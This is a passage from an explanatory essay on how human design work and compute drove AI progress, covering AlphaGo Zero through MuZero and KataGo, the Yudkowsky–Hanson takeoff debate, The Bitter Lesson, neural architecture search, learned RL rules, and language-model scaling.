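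2. **Move.** The more often the search tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it. After the first 30 moves it always plays the one it tried most. It also saves the share of simulations that each move received.
3. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which the program records as +1 or −1.
4. **Training.** The computer adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the saved shares and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The error that training reduces is (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result, v the network's estimate of it, π the saved share for each move and p the network's probability for that move.
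5. **Comparison.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The better network then plays the next 25,000 training games.

The loop works because even a weak network plays better with search than without it. The network learns to imitate the moves that the search found, which helps the next search find better ones. The results of the games correct the network's errors in judging who is winning.

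In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips designed for neural networks) to AlphaGo Lee's 48. Training needed far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, a single copy of the program would have taken about nine years to play 4.9 million games, so DeepMind must have run roughly a thousand copies at once.

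### What the human examples had been worth

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and rated it against the earlier versions, allowing five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating | Human games and hand-designed features? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | Yes |
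| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | 5,185 | No |

AlphaGo Master used the same training method as AlphaGo Zero and the same kind of network and search, but it began by imitating human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master was rated 1,119 points above Lee, which also had that human help. Zero, which did not, was rated 327 points above Master. The second comparison is rough because Master and Zero may also have differed in network size and training time. Still, most of the improvement after March 2016 seems to have come from better designs by DeepMind's researchers, and a smaller part from dropping the human examples.

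One of DeepMind's own experiments supports this. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games, varying only the architecture. Two changes that people had devised made the program stronger. Switching to layers with shortcut connections, as used in the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

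Human examples did hold back a program that relied on them entirely. A network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture, trained only to imitate human moves, played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go, such as that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero did not use those facts, and it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. They trained a separate copy for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and 64 newer TPUs to adjust the weights.

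| Game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) | 60–0–40 |

Stockfish was the strongest kind of hand-built chess program, with features and search shortcuts that experts had refined for decades. AlphaZero passed it after four hours of training. In their match, AlphaZero scored 64%, counting draws as half, a lead of about 100 Elo points. That gap is much smaller than those between versions of AlphaGo, partly because strong chess programs draw so often. The programs also did not have equal computing power, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors. But AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and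 its play improved more when both programs had longer to think, so in chess, too, the learned system now made better use of extra compute.

AlphaZero still needed people to program the rules of each game, because its search had to know what position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that removed this requirement. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move and predicts the next list, along with any points the move would score. A third part uses each list to suggest moves and estimate the final result. The network is trained only to make these predictions accurate, so the lists need not describe the board in a way a person would recognise. The search runs entirely on the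 predicted lists.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from the screen images and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Learning the rules therefore added little or no strength in board games, but it let the same method work where nobody had written a simulator for the search to use.

The next table sets out what people supplied to each program.

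| | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for judging positions | About 8,000 features | Patterns for playouts; the rest learned | None | None | None |
| Expert games | Experts' analysis of games | 30 million positions | None | None | None |
| Input | The same features | Stones, hand-designed features | Stones, recent positions | Pieces, recent positions, counts that the rules require | Recent positions or screen images |
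| Rules of the game | All | All, plus symmetries | All, plus symmetries | All | Legal moves for the current turn, and the score |
| Search method | Designed for chess | Designed | Designed | Designed | Designed |
| Architecture | No network | Designed | Designed | Designed | Designed |

The entries in the first four rows disappear from left to right, but those in the last two remain. DeepMind's researchers designed the search and the network for every program.

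### KataGo puts some knowledge back

AlphaZero's success left open whether human knowledge of Go could still help a developer without 5,000 TPUs. KataGo, which David Wu built while working at the trading firm Jane Street, provides some evidence. It learned from self-play, starting with random moves and using no human games. But Wu also changed the training method and gave the program a few facts about Go, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes.

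He compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about one-fiftieth of the computing.

To find out which changes mattered, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one change removed each time and estimated how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

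| Change | Specific to Go? | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Search deeply on only some turns, to finish more games | No | 1.37 |
| Make the search try unusual moves, but don't teach the network the bad ones | No | 1.25 |
| Add layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Also predict the final score and who will own each point on the board | Yes | 1.65 |
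| Supply Go features, and end finished games sooner | Yes | 1.55 |

Multiplying the separate speedups gives a factor of about 3.6 for the four general changes, about 2.6 for the two Go-specific ones, and 9.1 for all six, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short test runs understate the gains, several of which were still growing when the runs stopped, and that engineering explains some of the remaining difference. Go knowledge therefore accounts for a substantial part of the speedup he could measure, but not most of it.

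One of the Go features identifies ladders, a series of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, so supplying them saves the network a long search. Because KataGo also predicts ownership, it can learn from a lost game which part of the board it misjudged, whereas AlphaZero learns only that it lost. Wu concludes more generally that predicting the parts of a result helps a network predict the whole.

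Human ideas could therefore still replace a lot of compute in 2019. Better training methods helped anyone with 27 GPUs more than all the extra chips they could realistically have bought. But the savings didn't reduce the demand for compute for long. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's original run took 513 GPU-days, and its later, stronger networks took more than 15,000.

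### The argument over rapid takeoff

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about what they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to improve itself might far surpass everything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AI to improve along with the wider economy, because he thought ability depends mainly on a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts that no single project could build.

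Nine years later, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's result as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and it came from a single laboratory, not a market in specialised components. Within two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Yudkowsky argued that since this had happened without any self-improvement, progress with self-improvement could be faster still.

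Hanson replied that he had never denied that researchers would find more tools that were simple and powerful. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and each was superhuman at its own task without bringing general intelligence close. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he thought the details of how they were combined mattered more than any one tool. One more tool that was good at one game was therefore little evidence. He added that progress, averaged over all fields, had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries.

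Both arguments look different given what Go provides. A computer can simulate the game perfectly with little computation, and the rules determine who won. Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Silver and colleagues write that humanity's knowledge of Go came from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero's first run also took millions of games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. Yudkowsky's comparison of three days with centuries therefore largely reflects how much faster computers play Go than people do. A faster computer cannot make a medical trial or a new factory run thousands of times faster.

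Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system, and said that Hanson's side would now have to assume that the real world holds information which AI systems cannot pick up quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. MuZero provides a little evidence, because it learned how each game works without being given the rules. But it needed a huge supply of easily generated experience from the real games, including about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. Looking further ahead also helped it much less in Atari than in Go, probably because its predictions were less accurate there.

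The two years of rapid progress are also weaker evidence about self-improvement than they might seem. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play, but people at DeepMind redesigned the program between versions, and the ratings suggest that their redesigns produced most of the gain.

Hanson's comparison with sorting methods understated what DeepMind had found. Within two months the same method worked in chess and shogi, and within two years it worked in dozens of video games. His estimate of centuries also now looks far too long. But each game needed its own training run, and every game had a score and allowed unlimited practice. Hanson was right that success in such games was weak evidence about tasks without those advantages.

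*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares predictions that the two men made between 2008 and 2013 with what happened afterwards, and judges Hanson slightly more accurate overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to type in the world's common knowledge as millions of logical statements, would not lead to general AI, while Hanson had thought it promising. But Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than compute, and estimated that a computer from 2008, or possibly even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. AI instead advanced mostly through larger training runs. Neither man's record shows what will happen when AI does the research. It suggests that, outside games, AI needed a large store of human knowledge, as Hanson thought, but that people did not have to enter it by hand.

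### "The Bitter Lesson"

The most influential essay on this history, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), also centres on compute. Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as AlphaGo Zero did), draws on chess, Go, speech and vision to argue that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He bases this on four observations about the past.

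He first says that AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. Deep Blue's features, XCON's rules and the hand-designed image features are all examples of this.

His next claim, that this always helps in the short term, is too strong, since nobody could make it work well for judging positions in Go. But it generally did help where people had usable knowledge, and KataGo shows that it could still help a program of AlphaZero's type.

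According to the third observation, built-in knowledge stops helping in the long run and can get in the way of progress. Image recognition fits this well, because the best hand-designed system of 2012 was no better than the previous year's winner. Chess fits poorly, because programs with hand-written evaluation improved steadily for twenty years after Deep Blue and were still improving when AlphaZero overtook them. The clearest sign of knowledge getting in the way is AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master, which was a modest part of the total gain.

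Sutton says that breakthroughs come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. AlphaZero, AlexNet and the deep networks that took over speech recognition are good examples.

Sutton attributes the pattern to computing getting steadily cheaper. A research project lasts a few years, during which the available compute seems roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Soon afterwards much more compute becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better. Researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but time spent on one is taken from the other.

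Sutton's argument differs from the claim that human work sets the pace of AI. He says that hand-designed parts stop a program from benefiting as chips improve, and that once they are removed, progress depends on how quickly compute grows. Nothing in his essay implies that a laboratory would progress faster if it automated its researchers but could buy no more chips. People would also still have an important job, because Sutton wants them to invent methods that can discover knowledge about the world instead of building in what they already know.

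### How well the replies succeed

Sutton presents Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human knowledge. Nielsen objects that it was a victory for both, because Deep Blue used 8,000 hand-designed features. He also complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no timescale, so a researcher can't use the lesson to decide what to do over the next five or ten years. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but says he has no evidence for this.

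Silver and colleagues review earlier chess programs that learned. NeuroChess, from 1995, won only 13% of its games against an ordinary program of the time, even with 175 hand-designed features. Giraffe reached the level of an international master in 2015, but it had better chips and came eighteen years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Nielsen is right about the timing and about what Deep Blue was. Sutton's long-run claim still holds in chess because a purely learned program did eventually win, though a team that had followed his lesson in 1997 would have kept losing for about twenty years first.

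The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning had moved human work elsewhere without removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. They also choose the architecture and training procedure for each new problem, and collect and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to omit this work when claiming that AI succeeds without human knowledge. He also thought that relying on ever more compute was unsustainable, because chip improvements were slowing and only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs.

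The forecast about compute did badly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* estimates that the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. Chips improved far more slowly than that, so developers must have been buying many more of them. Brooks was right about who could afford this, although KataGo showed that better methods could let a much smaller group achieve some of the results.

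Brooks's main argument is stronger. DeepMind's own experiment found that two choices of architecture added about 1,200 Elo points, so a great deal of human skill went into the program that "learned without human knowledge". But Brooks doesn't show that this took as much work as earlier programs did, and the range of games suggests that the work was more widely useful. Deep Blue's features were useless outside chess, while DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaZero's network and search once and used them for three games with almost no changes.

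## Letting machines design neural networks, 2016–2021

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity said before Brooks that deep learning had moved human work elsewhere. His *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* (2016) argues that whenever a person imposes a design decision the network could not have learned, that person is in effect hard-coding a feature.

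Merity's main example was the convolutional network, because people had decided that the same small grids of weights should slide across the whole image. He pointed out that this suits some images badly. The screen of the video game Dota 2 combines a view of the game world with a small map and panels of numbers, and weights that are good at reading the numbers are wasted on the rest. A network without the built-in grids might learn that neighbouring pixels are related, but only with much more data and time, and no standard method let it learn to reuse weights.

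Merity granted that designing architectures was more general work than designing features, but he thought most architectures were as specific to one task as the old features had been. He thought an algorithm should ideally choose the architecture, but he considered existing attempts limited.

### How neural architecture search works

Later that year two Google researchers published a far more ambitious attempt. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Like most later systems, theirs had three parts:

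1. **Search space.** People first list the architectures that the search may consider. For each convolutional layer, Zoph and Le allowed four heights and four widths for the sliding grid of weights, and four choices for the number of grids. That makes 64 combinations per layer, so a six-layer network could take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, forms. The search could also choose which earlier layers fed into each layer.
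2. **Search method.** A small network called the controller outputs one choice after another until it has specified a whole architecture. Its choices are random at first. After each result, the computer adjusts the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log P. Here P is the probability the controller gave to its choices, R is the resulting score and b is the recent average score. Choices that led to above-average scores therefore become more likely.
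3. **Scoring.** The computer builds the proposed network, trains it on 45,000 photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The score is based on that accuracy.

The goal is to find the architecture a that minimises the validation error L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) are the weights that minimise the training error L_train(w, a). The method takes a lot of compute because each architecture's weights must be trained before it can be evaluated.

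Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 networks. The researchers then tuned the best one's training settings, and a large version of it reached an error of 3.65%, compared with 3.46% for the best human design in their comparison. The system's design roughly matched the experts' best, using types of layer and connection that experts had invented.

### The falling cost of a search

The system ran on 800 GPUs at once. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that it ran for 28 days, which comes to 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation by searching only for two small blocks of layers, called cells. People fixed the overall layout and filled it with stacked copies of the cells.

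Their network, NASNet, also did well on ImageNet. It matched the best human design with 44% less computation per image, and its first guess was correct for 82.7% of images.

Later methods saved compute mostly by not training every candidate from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, in which all the candidates share the weights of one large network. DARTS, also from 2018, blends all the options, adjusts the blend by ordinary training and keeps the strongest options at the end. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reduced the compute further.

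| System | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, 2017 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | 4 | 2.76% |
| Four-hour search, 2019 | 0.17 | 2.82% |

The computing time needed to design a network fell more than 100,000-fold in three years, partly because chips got faster. Error rates did not improve after NASNet, and much of the improvement between the first two rows came from cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training photograph. Without cutout, NASNet's error was 3.41%. People devised cutout, and it also works on hand-designed networks.

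### Searched networks against random ones

A search is only useful if it finds better networks than picking at random from the same search space would. Early papers hardly checked this. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar note that the ENAS paper compared its method with a single random architecture.

"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (2019) gave random search a fairer test. Its version drew thousands of architectures from the DARTS search space, ranked them using shared weights instead of training each one separately, and fully trained the best. On CIFAR-10 its average error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. The paper also compared the two methods on language modelling, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Models were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of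 equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Random search scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7, but a second run of random search scored 56.5, so the difference between runs was larger than the difference between methods. A language model with a hand-designed architecture scored 54.4, better than any of them.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline. They drew one architecture at random, trained it without comparing it with any others, and repeated this ten times. They also ran each search method ten times, including NAO, which predicts an architecture's score before testing it.

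| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79% |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62% |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86% |
| One random architecture | 60.13 | 96.44% |

The random networks beat two of the three methods on text and lost to all three on images, but by less than half a percentage point.

Random networks from the search spaces performed well mainly because people had filled those spaces with good designs. Zoph and colleagues chose NASNet's 13 possible operations because they were common in published networks, and they copied the idea of repeating a block from successful human designs. A random draw from such a space recombines parts that experts have already tested. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2019), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst was 96.18% accurate and the best 97.56%,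 so even a perfect search could have gained little over the average of 97.03%. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, the average fell by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the hand-designed layout accounted for most of the networks' accuracy.

Training methods also mattered more than the search. Yang and colleagues found that adding common techniques, such as cutout and longer training, raised accuracy by over 3 points. The best of eight search methods gained 0.69 points on CIFAR-10. Across those eight methods and five sets of photographs, the networks they found did worse than random ones in 13 of 40 cases.

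Sharing weights among candidate networks cut the computation needed for a search about a thousandfold, but it also made the candidates' scores unreliable, so the searches worked badly. Yu and colleagues tested ENAS, which shares weights, on a set of 423,624 small networks whose true accuracy was already known. It had a 7% chance of beating random selection. When they scored each candidate by its true accuracy instead, the chance rose to 90%.

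So search can work when the scores are accurate and the options differ enough. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found substantial gains over random search on some larger and harder search spaces, even with shared weights. But a wider space takes longer to search. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off, since making more of the design decisions by hand makes good networks easier to find but new kinds of network less likely.

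### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the whole learning algorithm, including the rule for adjusting the weights. It built algorithms from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number.

Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The programs started empty. The system repeatedly took a random handful of programs, copied the one that scored best, changed the copy at random and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one, or rewrite a whole part. Each processor core tested thousands of programs a second, and the largest experiments used 10,000 processes.

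Random search was impractical here. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one program in ten million was as good as the standard method. Evolutionary search did better because it could build on partial successes.

In one experiment, AutoML-Zero rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard calculation of how each weight affects the error. Real and colleagues had made this easier by supplying only the operations such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program. They then removed those restrictions and searched for programs that could learn to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart. The best program was 84.06% accurate, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. The search had rediscovered several existing techniques, including adding noise to the input, scaling every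 adjustment to a standard size and combining the weights from different stages of training.

People still chose the tasks, labels, operations and three-part structure, and wrote the loop that fed in one example at a time. They also had to work out what the winning programs did, and sometimes had to rewrite a line by hand before a program would work well on new tasks. The system could not express a convolution, so it could not have produced even LeCun's 1989 network.

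### Why the Transformer mattered more

Architecture search did not clearly change the pace of progress in image recognition. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. The most efficient network at the end of that period was from the EfficientNet family, which White and colleagues include among the products of search. Search therefore contributed to the trend, but the compute needed fell steadily, with no obvious acceleration after 2016. A small change could have gone unnoticed, since estimates of the rate are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts the halving time at nine months, with a 95% range from under four months to more than two years.

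By 2019 a search that had once needed 800 GPUs took four hours on one. Choosing the size and arrangement of layers probably wasn't the bottleneck, because experts had already found arrangements close to the best that their own components allowed. If it had been, progress should have sped up noticeably. Some of the human work had also moved again, this time to designing search spaces. Real and colleagues complain that composing these carefully used up time that automation was meant to save.

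The largest change in architecture came from people. In 2017 a team at Google designed the Transformer, at first for translation. In its central operation, attention, the network calculates how relevant every other word in the passage is to each word, and mixes in information from each accordingly. The recurrent networks it replaced read one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words at once during training, which makes much better use of GPUs. In estimates of progress in language models, it ranks among the largest single gains in efficiency.

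The searches of the time could not have found a design based on attention. NASNet's 13 operations were convolutions, pooling operations that summarise a patch of the image, and an identity operation that leaves its input unchanged. For text, Zoph and Le's system could redesign the unit that read each word, but the network still had to read the words in order. Their controller used a form of attention to choose connections between layers, but it could not put attention into the networks it designed. In 2016, Merity wrote that no search procedure had yet been able to construct attention models.

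After people designed the Transformer, automated searches found ways to improve it. A 2019 search that started from the human design produced the Evolved Transformer, which beat the original on four translation tasks, according to *AutoTrans* (2020). But its extra complexity made it slow, and it needed more compute than the original to reach the same quality on a large collection of web text. *Primer* (2021) searched a more open-ended space of designs and aimed directly at saving compute. On the task used for the search, the resulting network needed less than half as much compute as a standard Transformer.

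The comparison somewhat favors human designers, because the Transformer is the one great success among thousands of human designs, most of them forgotten. The Transformer also did more than architecture search to reduce the work that Merity had complained about. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) describes how researchers soon adapted it from language to images. As a result, one human design replaced many task-specific ones.

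This history is mixed evidence for the claim that human work is the bottleneck. Architecture search automated the choice among known components, which gained little. People gained much more by inventing a new component. Nobody had automated that kind of invention, so the failure of architecture search to speed up progress doesn't show that automating invention would fail too. Language-model agents that write and test their own code, for example, don't need a fixed list of components.

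### A learning rule found by machine

Stronger evidence that machines can find new methods came from reinforcement learning, where an update rule determines how the weights of a learning program, or agent, change after each experience. People had developed the standard rules over decades. These rules usually have the agent predict its future rewards and then correct those predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to learn such a rule from data. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published a much stronger learned rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

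The rule is itself a neural network. Each agent chooses actions and outputs extra predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. The rule network takes in these outputs and the rewards, and determines how the agent should change. At first it is random and useless. Many agents learn with it at the same time, each in its own game, and the computer calculates how to adjust the rule network so that the agents would have performed better. Over many rounds, the rule improves. The extra predictions also become useful, and some come to anticipate large rewards.

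The team discovered one version of the rules on 57 Atari games and used it, unchanged, to train agents on two collections of games not used to discover it. The team discovered a second version using all 103 environments. Across several demanding sets of games, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules. The discovered rules also improved as the team added more games and more varied ones.

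DiscoRL weakens the conclusion, which architecture search had seemed to support, that machines can only rearrange what people have already invented. The team did not give it a menu of known rules, and it improved with more experience, as Sutton would expect. But it has so far been demonstrated only in games, and people designed the agents, the rule network and the procedure that improves that network. It's also hard to tell how this way of finding rules compares with the alternatives. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between them.

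## Large models trained on raw text, and where their progress came from, 2018–2024

While some researchers tried to automate the design of networks, others were short of labels, because every new task needed its own set of examples with correct answers. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* recounts that many researchers worked on getting more out of fewer labels, but that the shortage ended only when developers found a training task that didn't need them.

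### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text already contains the token that comes next, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right token. Training reduces the average of these errors, known as the loss. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 3.0 if it always gave it one twentieth.

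OpenAI's *Better language models* describes GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion weights. In 2019 the company trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could then attempt several other tasks, including summarization, without training specific to them. The model learns such skills because they help it predict text. For instance, if a page gives each English sentence followed by its French version, a model that can translate will predict the French words better.

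*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that an open copy of GPT-2's training text contains about 9 billion tokens. Each token is a training example that no one had to label. A person labelling one example a second would need about 1,250 working years to produce as many.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained with the same objective. Users could set it a task without changing its weights by typing a few worked examples, such as three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word. Four years earlier, Google had built a network specifically for translation and trained it on translated text. GPT-3 often did worse than such specialised systems, but it no longer needed labelled training data or most of the design work for each new task.

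### Where people came back in

People still had to choose the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from links that Reddit users had voted up, so those users had in effect filtered the web. By 2025, according to Patel and Han, the makers of open text collections started with scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. People designed the filter and decided what counted as an improvement, but they no longer judged the pages one by one.

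A model that has learned to continue web text also doesn't reliably do what a user wants. It may follow a question with more questions, because web pages often list them. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which relied on about 40 contractors. GPT-3 learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

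The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The test favoured InstructGPT, because the raters judged how well each model followed instructions and GPT-3 had never been trained to do that. Even so, feedback from a few dozen people made the model more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did. In 2022, human feedback was a bottleneck in making models useful, though not in making them better at predicting text.

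Developers soon looked for ways to use fewer raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, people write a short list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, it compares pairs of answers, and its choices train the reward model in place of human ratings. Anthropic used the model's choices only for harmlessness and kept human ratings for helpfulness.

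Models also began to supply training material for other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Human-written data was still a large business. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. People were supplying a tiny share of the examples a model learned from, but the paid work of producing and checking data had probably grown. This fits Brooks's complaint that deep learning moves human work elsewhere, although one set of demonstrations now improved a model at thousands of tasks.

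### What ten times more compute buys

Free labels let developers keep enlarging their models and collections of text, and the results turned out to be quite predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the loss of a Transformer, now known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, state it as follows:

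L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real training runs. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations.

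With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. The best compromise minimizes the reducible loss, which is the sum of the last two terms, and that minimum shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a value of about 0.154 for αβ/(α+β) in Hoffmann's models.

Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of the reducible loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, of which 1.9 is irreducible. A developer with ten times the compute and no new ideas could train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. The loss would fall to 2.6, and the perplexity from 18 to 13. Halving the reducible loss would take about 90 times the compute.

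The exponent varies between experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on their own small models, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. With that exponent, ten times the compute leaves 81% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

People decided how to divide compute between model size and training text, and developers who followed the standard advice got it wrong for two years. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann's group found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because it fitted its formula to small models.

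Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody noticed the mistake sooner because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of very expensive runs. If he is right, compute for experiments was the bottleneck, and more researchers with the same chips would not have found the mistake much earlier.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, calls roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Several groups have tried to measure how much research and scaling each contributed to progress.

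### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then altered the Chinchilla formula, multiplying N and D by factors that grow steadily with the year of publication, so that newer models were treated as if they were larger and had learned from more text than they really had. They estimated the rate of progress in methods from the factors that best fit the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

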